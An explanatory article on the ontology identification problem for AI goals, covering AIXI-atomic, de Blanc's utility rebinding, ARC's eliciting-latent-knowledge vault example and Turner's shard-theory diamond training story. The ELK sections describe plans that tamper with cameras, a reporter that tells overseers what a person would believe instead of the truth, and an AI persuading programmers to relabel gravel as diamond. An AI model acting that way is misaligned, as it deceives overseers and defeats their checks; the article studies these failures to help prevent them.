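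Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.999999 to a quantum universe and 0.000001 to an atomic universe with a giant computer in it. Its utility function depends on type-6 atoms. The agent's model of the quantum universe contains none, so utility there is 0 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore chooses its actions based only on their expected effects in the atomic universe, even though it considers that universe very unlikely.

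| Action | Diamond made if the universe is quantum | Utility, quantum universe | Utility, atomic universe | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build diamond factories | 1,000,000 tonnes | 0 | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Signal to the imagined operators | none | 0 | 5 | 0.000005 |
| Do nothing | none | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The agent sends the signal. It would still do so if the atomic universe had a probability of one in 10³⁰, because the expected utility of every action would shrink by the same factor. It would also do so if the function returned 1,000 for the quantum universe instead of 0, because every expected utility would rise by 999.999. A utility function that could recognize diamond in the quantum universe would give the factories an expected utility of about 999,999, and the one-in-a-million hypothesis would hardly affect the agent's choice.

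*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, mentions a system with the goal of locating somebody's sister when that person has no sister. A human detective would close the case, as people usually give up a goal that turns out to rest on a mistake. But an agent whose only goal was to maximize the expected number of sisters found would keep searching wherever she had the slightest chance of existing, because no other action would have any expected value.

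Programmers now know about quantum mechanics, so they could write the utility function in terms of quantum fields and avoid this failure. Yudkowsky answered that physicists had known about quantum fields for less than a century, too short a time to be sure that nothing is more fundamental. He wanted a design that does not depend on having the final physics, or at least a prominent note saying that it does. Commenters on Arbital objected that the diamond example itself creates the difficulty by tempting designers to write a model of the world by hand.

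### Reattaching the goal when the model changes

People who liked diamonds still liked them after physicists discovered the nucleus. They concluded that carbon atoms had always consisted of a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons. Yudkowsky calls the task of getting an agent to react in this sensible way the utility rebinding problem.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the problem earlier, using the example of an agent with a classical physics model of the world whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If they replace its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc noted that AIXI avoids this problem because its inputs keep the same format whatever it learns.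 He found that unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

Even a small change to an agent's model of the world can make its goal ambiguous. De Blanc imagined an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. Most plausibly, it should now go to the new right-hand end. De Blanc allowed that, with some stretching, one could also argue for the position one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. A person would settle this by remembering why they wanted to stand there, but the agent has only its old definition of the goal.

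Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that new theories about what things are made of should not, by default, change what anyone values. If a species valued warmth and then learned that heat is the motion of particles, it should go on valuing warmth. The article presents this as a principle about how one ought to reason and doesn't supply a procedure that a program could follow. De Blanc had offered a formula for utility rebinding, though he called it ad hoc and it was too slow for large models. Yudkowsky's statement that there were no candidate formulas was therefore slightly too strong.

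How hard rebinding is depends on how the new theory relates to the old one. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems of different difficulty. The easiest are those in which a "bridge law" connects each old category to a new one, as physicists connected heat to the motion of molecules. "A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons" is a bridge law of this sort. The move to quantum mechanics is harder to bridge because it does more than split old objects into smaller ones. Electrons spread over several atoms, and bonding between two atoms becomes a matter of degree. The diamond formula needs a yes or no for each atom, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and the old definition doesn't indicate where it should go.

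An agent that could actually be built would also need what Yudkowsky calls a multi-level map, because it could not model the world atom by atom. It would know that an aeroplane consists of atoms, but it would think about wings when working on aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry, and nuclei when designing a reactor. Its records might describe a warehouse as holding forty tonnes of diamond without listing any atoms. The utility function would have to treat that entry and the atoms in a chemistry simulation as the same substance, without counting anything twice. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a formal account of how to reason about probabilities with such a map, even given infinite computing power.

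Multi-level maps also explain why he expected trouble to arise long before an AI discovered any new physics. An AI that is getting smarter will find more efficient ways to store what it knows far more often than anyone revises the theory of matter. Suppose it starts describing a crystal by its lattice type, dimensions and a short list of defects, which takes much less memory than a list of atoms. The diamonds have not changed and the AI's predictions are as good as before, but a utility function that searches for type-6 atoms now finds nothing in a warehouse full of diamond.

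Instead of scoring everything zero, the AI might still represent small molecules atom by atom, but not diamond crystals. Neopentane, whose central carbon atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms, would then still count as diamond while real diamonds would not, so the AI would have a reason to turn its diamonds into neopentane gas.

Not every such failure is equally dangerous. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 ranking by another alignment researcher, Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong saw no danger in a crisis that leaves an AI unable to understand the world, and little in one that scrambles its goal so completely that it can't affect whatever it now cares about. He gave the highest rating, "maximal", to a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the goal, because people would find the change hard to detect. By that standard, AIXI-atomic is not the most worrying case, because an agent that ignored our world in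 favour of an imaginary one would probably look broken fairly soon. An agent whose notion of diamond had drifted might produce diamond for years before it did anything odd.

When Pärnpuu was writing in 2016, ontology identification was not yet a practical problem. Programmers either fixed the structure of a system's model themselves or kept control of the settings and tested the result. Proponents of shard theory claim that training can avoid the problem even for an AI that learns its own concepts.

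### When redrawing a category is a value judgment

Sometimes the agent can translate its goal in several ways, and no fact about the world determines which is right. For example, almost all natural carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but a few have seven or eight. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond explicitly ignores neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, which has eight. A goal written before anyone had heard of neutrons would refer only to "carbon", which does not settle whether the heavier nuclei count.

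Under a rule that accepts only carbon-12, an atom in a diamond counts if it and all four of its neighbours are carbon-12. In natural carbon the chance of that is about 0.989⁵, or 95 percent. Roughly one atom in twenty would not count, so the agent would have a reason to sort its carbon by weight before making any diamond. Under a rule that accepts any nucleus with six protons, nearly all of that sorting would be wasted effort. Further study of carbon would not show the agent which rule is right, because that depends on what the goal refers to.

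Hardly anyone would mind which rule the agent adopted for diamond, but people do care about the same kind of choice in Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. Someone who had only ever met humans and things like rocks could use the category "person" without trouble. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans. They can reason about means and ends, and they have empathy, but they lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside other phrases without limit.

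People who know and agree on all of this can still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. A programmer who rewrote the category "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities would settle that question, whether or not they noticed. So applying a formula for rebinding human values would mean making a moral decision about each new kind of borderline case.

Yudkowsky suggested that researchers might separate the question of borderline cases from a purely formal one, such as how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind. The agent could then refer the borderline cases to its programmers. But it would still have to recognize its programmers after its model of the world had changed, so the same problem might arise in identifying them.

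### The human version

Yudkowsky also compared the diamond maximizer's problem to the distress some people feel about physics. The Greek philosopher Democritus held that sweetness, bitterness and colour exist only by convention, and that in reality there are only atoms and empty space. Some people who take in this picture wonder where it leaves room for love, free will, or even people. On Yudkowsky's account, they have their own ontology identification problem, because they cannot find the things they value in a model that contains only atoms.

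Yudkowsky used evolution to explain why some people conclude that nothing matters when they learn that everything consists of atoms. Humans evolved built-in ways of representing the world, such as a three-dimensional space of colours and a habit of understanding other people by simulating them with one's own brain. They also evolved desires that attach to these representations, so that a flowering landscape looks beautiful and embarrassment in front of other people hurts. Picturing atoms triggers none of these desires. Someone who pictures one arrangement of atoms after another and feels nothing each time may conclude that no arrangement of atoms could matter, and so that nothing does. Yudkowsky thought this arguably had the same structure as a utility function that assigns value to diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms but not to diamonds made of protons and neutrons.

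Unlike AIXI-atomic, most people recover when their picture of the world changes. They keep their everyday model of friends and landscapes, use physics when they need it, and still care about much the same things. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, now out of common decency and not because of the Bible. People usually have several reasons for a goal. Someone may disapprove of stealing because a thief once robbed them, because they dislike dishonesty and because they fear the police, so the disapproval survives if one of these reasons disappears. AIXI-atomic's goal was linked to the world only through type-6 atoms. De Blanc suggested finding out which mental processes people use to reinterpret their values, so that the builders of an agent meant to serve those values could learn from them.

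## Proposed ways to find diamonds in an AI's model of the world

The oldest proposal is de Blanc's formula for utility rebinding, which compares an agent's old model of the world with its new one and matches the parts that behave alike. Later proposals are methods for finding the diamonds in a single model that nobody fully understands.

### Translating a goal from the old model to the new one

De Blanc treats a model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the machine moves to another state, which determines what the agent is likely to see. The programmers have given every state of the old model a utility. To carry these utilities over to a new model, de Blanc looks for a function φ that matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one, each with a probability. The new state's utility is the average utility of its matches, weighted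 by those probabilities.

He also needs a function in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of functions, either model can imitate the other. The agent can predict the result of a move directly in the new model, or it can translate its position into the old model, make the move there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and so should the models' predictions of what the agent will see. De Blanc's program therefore tries to minimize the total disagreement:

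Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of where move *x* leads in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of what the agent sees in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second gives less probability to what the first predicts. (The printed formula has an extra φ or φ⁻¹ in the terms with A. De Blanc's explanation in words leaves them out, and the tables only fit together without them.)

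His test case was the corridor that turns out to have five positions instead of four. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. Standing at the right end has a utility of 1 and every other position 0. The best of ten runs, each from a random starting point, gave this translation:

| New position | Matching old position | Utility |
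| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

So the agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. The translation still makes some bad predictions. An agent that steps right from the middle of the new corridor always reaches position 4. In the old model, it starts from position 2 or 3 and steps to 3 or 4, and translating back gives new position 4 a probability of only 36 percent and new position 5 about 50 percent. No choice of φ could remove every such error, because a model with four positions cannot exactly reproduce one with five.

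The other candidate answer was to stand one step short of the end, which would match new position 4 with the old right end. This translation fails because an agent at position 4 sees neither end of the corridor. The old model gives that observation zero probability at the right end, so D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) would be infinite.

The method's reliance on what the agent sees is also its main weakness, as *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) pointed out. Suppose the new model includes a side room with a screen, where the agent would see exactly what it would see at the right end, whatever moves it made. De Blanc's formula matches the side room with the right end, because this reproduces all the old model's predictions. The agent is then scored as if it had reached the right end when it is only in front of a screen. A person would want to translate the side room as "a place that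 looks like the right end", but the old model has no such state.

### Yudkowsky's suggestions for a readable model

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested keeping AIXI's wide range of explanations but requiring each one to use a format people can read. His example was the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects that repeats at each time step. He thought such networks could represent any program with limited memory, so the agent could still model new physics, unlike AIXI-atomic. The arrows also let a designer ask what caused a picture, a question that has no clear meaning for an arbitrary program.

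He hoped that in a rich enough format, the simplest accurate model would already contain diamond as one of its many categories. But the simplest network might simulate a program that in turn simulates the world. The network's arrows would then connect parts of the simulated computer, and the diamonds would be as hard to find as they are in AIXI's programs.

If the format did work, designers would still have to pick out the right category, which they could do by searching for a description. Yudkowsky's example describes a carbon atom as a thing made of six smaller things near six of a second kind and six of a third, sharing some of its parts with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. The sixes distinguish carbon from silicon, whose crystals have the same tetrahedral arrangement. The designers could repeat the search whenever the model changed, as a method of utility rebinding.

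The designers would need a good guess about how the model represents carbon, though. If the model stores a crystal as a lattice type and a set of dimensions, this search would find nothing. The description also requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon's other isotopes, probably by accident. Those isotopes make up about one in ninety natural carbon atoms.

Designers could instead show the AI labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures labelled "diamond". Every photograph has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the camera, and the person who decided to take it. Changing the lamp and the camera between pictures would rule out some of these causes, but not any that were present every time. Yudkowsky also described a problem, which he credited to Christiano, that distant superintelligences could run huge numbers of simulated AIs that receive the same pictures.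 An AI that knew this and could not tell whether it was simulated might conclude that the most probable cause of its pictures was a superintelligence's computer.

When the search or the pictures left several candidates, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of all of them. He thought this mattered most when the candidates called for different plans. The AI would need to be able to find its programmers and have the right attitude to their answers. If its goal were to make whatever the programmers called diamond, it could succeed by persuading them to apply the word to gravel. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat the meaning of "diamond" as a historical fact that its actions could not change.

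He did not present any of these ideas as a solution. He thought ontology identification was one of the problems that developers might avoid in practice, at least for a limited AI with known algorithms whose programmers could read changes to its model as they happened. Developers now train large neural networks, so they do not choose the format of the AI's model of the world.

### The diamond in the vault

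Christiano and colleagues' report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit Christiano founded, replaces the readable model with a learned one. In its example, an AI operates a building full of locks, sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, is a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a plan whose footage they like.

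Some plans make the footage look good without keeping the diamond safe, for example by swapping the stone for a fake or putting a screen in front of the camera. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC wanted a method that would work however sophisticated the plans became. Its researchers noted that the predictor must somehow take the screen into account to predict the footage so accurately. They called the task of getting this information out of the predictor "eliciting latent knowledge".

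The obvious approach is to attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has calculated about the diamond into an answer. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

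| Case | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The door locks and the thief leaves | Diamond on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes it behind a convincing screen | Diamond on its pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only cases like those in the top two rows, because nobody can reliably label cases like the third. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it makes the same mistakes.

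In ARC's example, the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. A person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator checks the points one by one until it finds the diamond, then picks the matching value. ARC could not find a training method that was sure to produce the direct translator, even though its task looks easy.

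One proposal was to have people run the vault themselves and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that used physics nobody had learned.

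ARC then considered having AI assistants teach people new science so that those people could label harder cases. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to get good predictions than doing science, in which case people would never catch up with the predictor. They might instead adopt the best predictive model as their own, but that model might not contain the concept of a diamond, which brings back the original problem.

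Other attempts penalized reporters for properties that the human simulator was likely to have. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. But the human model has a fixed size, so if the predictor is large enough, the translator is more complex. A penalty on computing time was more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but ARC could not show that the saving would always be large enough.

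ARC later held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. A bad reporter can beat this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it probably will. ARC chose to work on the worst case, and its researchers wrote that if they were given a powerful AI tomorrow, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They also limited themselves to plain questions with clear answers. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a doubt about going beyond such questions. Extending a concept to very unfamiliar situations may depend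 on what people value, as it does when they decide whether a chimpanzee is a "person", and it is hard to see how a few plain factual questions could supply that information. A commenter replied that people often learn each other's concepts from a few examples and can tell when someone has understood.

### Diamond as the usual reason that observations go together

ARC's next idea was to identify an object by the reason its signs appear together. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* demonstrates this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Imagine scientists who don't know the rules and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on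 about 0.0001 percent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often.

The scientists train a network to predict the readings, then search the network for an explanation of the excess. One simple explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear at the start, with nothing in their way, and take 100 steps to travel from A to B. By a rough calculation, this happens 0.004 percent of the time, forty times the chance rate. When the pattern turns up again, a program can check whether the events in the explanation took place, so the scientists don't need to know what a glider is made of. If the sensors fired for some other reason, the program reports that there may have been no glider.

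In the vault example, the method would look for the usual reason that cameras show a diamond, and flag any plan whose footage shows one for a different reason. Nobody would need to label examples of clever tampering, since tampering only has to be unusual for the method to catch it.

The method also flags unusual events that are harmless. In the Game of Life, some patterns act as guns that fire a stream of gliders, and a detector trained only on gliders that formed by chance may reject these. ARC hoped to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider and not whatever produced it, but was unsure whether this would work. Even if it did, ARC expected the method to reject an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry, because the copy's colour, seeds and flavour would come from a copying machine. ARC came to regard this as the right answer. However,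 the rule might exclude everything a diamond maximizer made, since the maximizer would want to use methods that nobody had tried. The AI in the strawberry problem would face the same difficulty with its biotechnology.

By 2025 ARC was studying the more basic question of whether someone who has only a network's weights can estimate its average output as accurately as someone who runs it on random inputs with the same computing budget. If not, their explanation of the network is missing something. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, and challenged other researchers to explain one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. These networks are far simpler than a predictor that could run a vault. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model knows is still some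 variation on asking it.

### Concepts that any learner might form

ARC planned for a predictor with concepts very unlike ours. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the structure of the world makes such a predictor less likely. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect far away, that the little that does corresponds roughly to the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at the same concepts. On this view, an AI that became good at prediction would have something like "diamond" in its model without anyone building it in.

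The mathematical version concerns hidden variables, which a model uses to explain what it observes. For example, you can learn the type and spacing of a diamond's crystal lattice from either of two distant chunks of it. Once you know the lattice, you learn almost nothing more about one chunk by examining the other. Wentworth calls a variable with both properties a natural latent.

In 2025 he and David Lorell proved that variables of this kind can be translated between models. Suppose that a person and an AI make the same predictions about the two chunks, and that the AI's model contains a variable V that accounts for everything the chunks have in common, so that they are independent once V is fixed. The lattice can be worked out from either chunk. If it could still vary once V was fixed, the chunks would be correlated, so the lattice must be calculable from V. The theorem holds approximately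 when its conditions are only approximately true.

This does not give designers a way to find V or do the calculation. If the AI simulates every atom, the complete state of its simulation qualifies as V, and the theorem then implies only that a complete description of the atoms determines the lattice. The difficulty with the reporter was that the translation might be very long, and the theorem does not limit its length. Human opinions about diamonds are also a regular feature of the world, so a good learner might form both "there is a diamond" and "people think there is a diamond".

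Wentworth had earlier posed what he called the pointers problem, the question of what in the environment, or in someone else's model of it, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model. Christiano and colleagues considered this essentially the same as ontology identification. They thought a mismatch in basic physics, like AIXI-atomic's, was a useful mental picture but not very likely. They worried more about networks whose internal workings are a mess that people would not recognize as concepts of any kind.

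### Reading concepts out of neural networks

Interpretability researchers, who study neural networks from the inside, have found them tidier than many people expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata was disputing the standard view that a single neuron usually mixes several unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic's researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

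These results are good news for the easiest version of the vault, in which a single neuron records whether the diamond is in the room and the owner reads that neuron. The researchers at ARC had discussed this case and warned that the neuron might instead stand for "a person would think there is a diamond", but they thought its connections to other neurons could show which of the two it stood for. They expected the hard cases to be those in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. Someone who searches through enough complicated functions can find almost any structure they want.

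Language models learn from text by people, who often use the word "diamond", so finding neurons in these models that neatly match human concepts is weaker evidence about an AI that gets its concepts by discovering new science. Finding the concept is also only half of the diamond task, because an AI can have an excellent concept of diamond without having the goal of making any.

### Whether the difficulty comes from the example

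A commenter on Arbital objected that because diamond is so easy to define, designers are tempted to write the AI's model of the world by hand. The commenter argued that nobody would try this with human values, and that it is almost as obvious a dead end for diamond. Serious proposals, in the commenter's view, would define the AI's behaviour in terms of its perceptions and let it learn which words go with which things. An AI that had learned what a programmer is could then use the same method to find the programmers again after its model of physics changed. According to the commenter, Bostrom had independently had the same reaction, and MIRI staff fell back on a subtler justification when pressed.

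This is a good criticism of AIXI-atomic, which fails because somebody fixed its list of possible universes in advance. It has less force against ARC's vault, where the predictor learns its own concepts and the designers still cannot be sure whether they are rewarding it for a safe diamond or for convincing footage. The commenter agreed that getting agents "to actually care about stuff in the real world" was a real problem, and objected mainly to this way of attacking it.

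Yudkowsky restated the worry in item 19 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), this time without any hand-written physics. He wrote that nobody knows how to use loss functions (the scores that training tries to reduce), sensory inputs or rewards to make an AI's goal point at particular things in the environment. In principle, these methods work only for goals that are fairly simple functions of the sense data and the reward. Any given webcam image could come from a world with a bad outcome, so no rule about webcam images can guarantee a good outcome.

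The claim about webcams is hard to dispute. The training signal is the same for a diamond and a perfect fake, but this does not show which of the two a trained AI would come to want. In the vault, the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score, so something other than the score must determine which one training produces. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the same item, writing that a goal could end up pointing at the environment by accident, and that human goals had done so at least partially.

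## A shard-theory story of training an AI to value diamonds

People care about particular things in the world, such as their friends and their dogs, although nobody gave them a definition of a friend or a dog. Yudkowsky saw this as an accident, but proponents of shard theory see it as an ordinary result of learning from reward, which trainers could bring about on purpose. In 2022, Alex Turner applied the idea to diamonds in a step-by-step story about training a robot.

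### How reward builds a shard

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight triggers a reward in the person's brain. The brain then picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and makes them more likely to recur in similar situations. Those thoughts might include deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. In time the person develops a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are around or when a plan involves them.

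For artificial networks, Turner mostly had in mind policy-gradient reinforcement learning, in which the network gives each possible action a probability. After the network takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward R, the simplest algorithm of this kind changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave the action, ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in situations like *s*, and a negative one makes it less likely. R affects only the size and sign of the change and is not an input to the network, so the formula does not require the network to represent reward, let alone want it.

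Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a bin. The network is processing trash and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Turner argues that when the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no motive to press it. The AI wants trash in bins, and it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an AI that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor.

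Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would inevitably travel across the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. A real robot that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think training pushes real systems toward being AIXI.

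He still expected trained agents to care about reward somewhat, as a weaker motive that forms after others. In November 2022 he corrected his earlier statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because an update can build new computations as well as strengthen old ones.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) explains the same idea using the distinction between direct and amortized inference. A direct system works out the best action each time, as AIXI does, while an amortized system stores responses that have worked before. On this reading, shards are stored behaviours, so we should expect an agent to repeat what earned reward without aiming at reward. The author found it harder to see why stored behaviours should split into distinct shards, and what it would mean for shards inside a neural network to compete.

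### Training the robot

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is a training story, a format the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed for explaining how training would produce an AI with the intended motives. Turner's goal is an AI that makes lots of diamonds and protects its future diamond production from other AIs. This goal doesn't include human values, so the story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone.

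Training starts with a large network that learns to predict several kinds of data, such as text and images. To predict well, it has to form concepts, and Turner expects diamond to be one of them. He relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he improves the odds by choosing data with more diamond-related content than usual. Pope thinks brains learn in a similar way. He told AXRP in 2023 that most human thinking comes from learning to predict sensory input, and that a relatively small amount of reward learning then directs it, much as developers train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it with rewards.

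The trainers then give the network a memory and an output that controls a robot's body. They train it to copy recordings of people acting in a simulation, and afterwards transfer it to a real robot. In some of the recordings, people walk toward diamonds because they want them, so the robot sometimes approaches diamonds before anyone rewards it for doing so. The recordings also push the network further toward a humanlike concept of diamond, since that concept helps explain the people's behavior.

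Next, the trainers put the robot near a diamond and reward it for approaching. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials. Many changes to the weights would make approaching more likely, but he expects the update to favour simple changes that use concepts the network already has, roughly "if there is a diamond, move toward it". He supports this with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of which behaviours a small change in the weights produces most easily. The kernel seems to adapt during training, so that networks most quickly learn things similar to what they have already learned.

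The robot might instead learn to approach gems, shiny things, or objects in general. To prevent this, the trainers replace the diamond with other things and penalize the robot for approaching them.

| In front of the robot | Reward for approaching | Rule that this case works against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | positive | none |
| Sapphire | negative | "go to gems" |
| White shiny object | negative | "go to shiny objects" |
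| Small object | negative | "go to small objects" |
| Five chairs | negative | "go to objects" |
| Nothing | none | none |

The trainers could also look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, and design situations that only the diamond feature sorts correctly. Charles Foster, who gave Turner feedback, suggested putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone. The diamond concept would then activate more strongly, and Turner thinks the update would be more likely to build on it.

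The argument depends on doing this early. At this stage the robot reacts to each scene more or less by reflex and doesn't know that it is in training, so it cannot pretend to like diamonds to protect some other goal. When the trainers penalize it for approaching a sapphire, the update weakens a real tendency to approach sapphires.

Turner's story does not require perfect trainers. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot as it turns away from a wall, the robot becomes slightly more inclined to turn away from walls. He expects the diamond shard to get gradually weaker as such mistakes become more common. The diamond shard also does not have to be the only shard, as long as it is a powerful one.

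### What the contrast cases do to the weights

A policy small enough to calculate by hand shows why the sapphires and the other objects matter. It has three inputs, each equal to 1 or 0, which record whether the object in view is a diamond, whether it is shiny, and whether it is small. The policy adds up the weights of the inputs that equal 1 to get a score *z*, and it approaches with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). All three weights start at 0, so at first it approaches everything half the time. The reward is +1 for approaching a diamond, −1 for approaching anything else, and 0 for staying put. Each time the robot approaches something, the policy-gradient formula changes the weight *w* of an input *x* by

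Δ*w* = η · R · (1 − *p*) · *x*

With η = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, one approach raises or lowers the weight of every active input by 0.1 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Suppose the batch includes the contrast cases, so the robot meets 20 small, shiny diamonds, 10 small, shiny sapphires, 10 large white shiny objects and 10 small dull ones. It approaches half of each group.

- Ten approaches to diamonds raise all three weights by 1.0.
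- Five approaches to sapphires lower the shiny and small weights by 0.5.
- Five approaches to large shiny objects lower the shiny weight by another 0.5.
- Five approaches to small dull objects lower the small weight by another 0.5.

The diamond weight ends at 1.0 and the other two return to 0. If the batch contains only the 20 diamonds, nothing lowers any weight, so all three end at 1.0.

The table shows the results of one update and of ten updates on the same kind of batch, assuming the robot approaches exactly as often as its probabilities predict.

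| | Diamonds only, 1 update | Diamonds only, 10 updates | With contrast cases, 1 update | With contrast cases, 10 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond weight | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Shiny weight | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Small weight | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Chance of approaching a diamond | 95% | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Chance of approaching a sapphire | 88% | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| Chance of approaching a large shiny object | 73% | 84% | 50% | 18% |

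Trained on diamonds alone, the policy earns almost all the available reward, but it would also approach 96 percent of sapphires. A trainer who showed it only diamonds would not discover this. When training includes the contrast cases, the policy takes longer to learn to approach diamonds, but the diamond input ends up controlling its choice, and the other two inputs make it less likely to approach.

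Chairs and empty floor would change nothing in this example, because they activate none of the three inputs. A real network has many more inputs, so it could learn from the chairs too. The example also gives the policy a diamond input from the start, whereas in Turner's story the network learns to detect diamonds in pretraining. If a fourth input for "looks like a diamond to a person" equalled 1 in exactly the same cases as the diamond input, its weight would grow just as fast. This is one of the critics' objections to the story.

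### Harder tasks and riskier choices

Once the robot reliably approaches diamonds, the trainers give it harder tasks, including simulated chess games and increasingly difficult real-world mazes. Every task ends with the robot near a diamond, where it gets its reward. A robot that solves a maze probably realized at the start that there was a diamond at the end, so the update strengthens the diamond shard along with the maze-solving skills it used. Updates strengthen the diamond shard in every task but maze-solving only in mazes, so the diamond shard grows the most overall.

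The network also keeps learning to predict its surroundings during this phase, and may learn stranger and more advanced concepts than "diamond". Turner argues that these are unlikely to take over the robot's decisions, because the robot already gets the reward by using its diamond concept, which leaves only small updates to train a replacement. In the small policy, an approach adds 0.1 to the diamond weight when the policy approaches half of the diamonds it sees, but only 0.015 once it approaches 92 percent of them.

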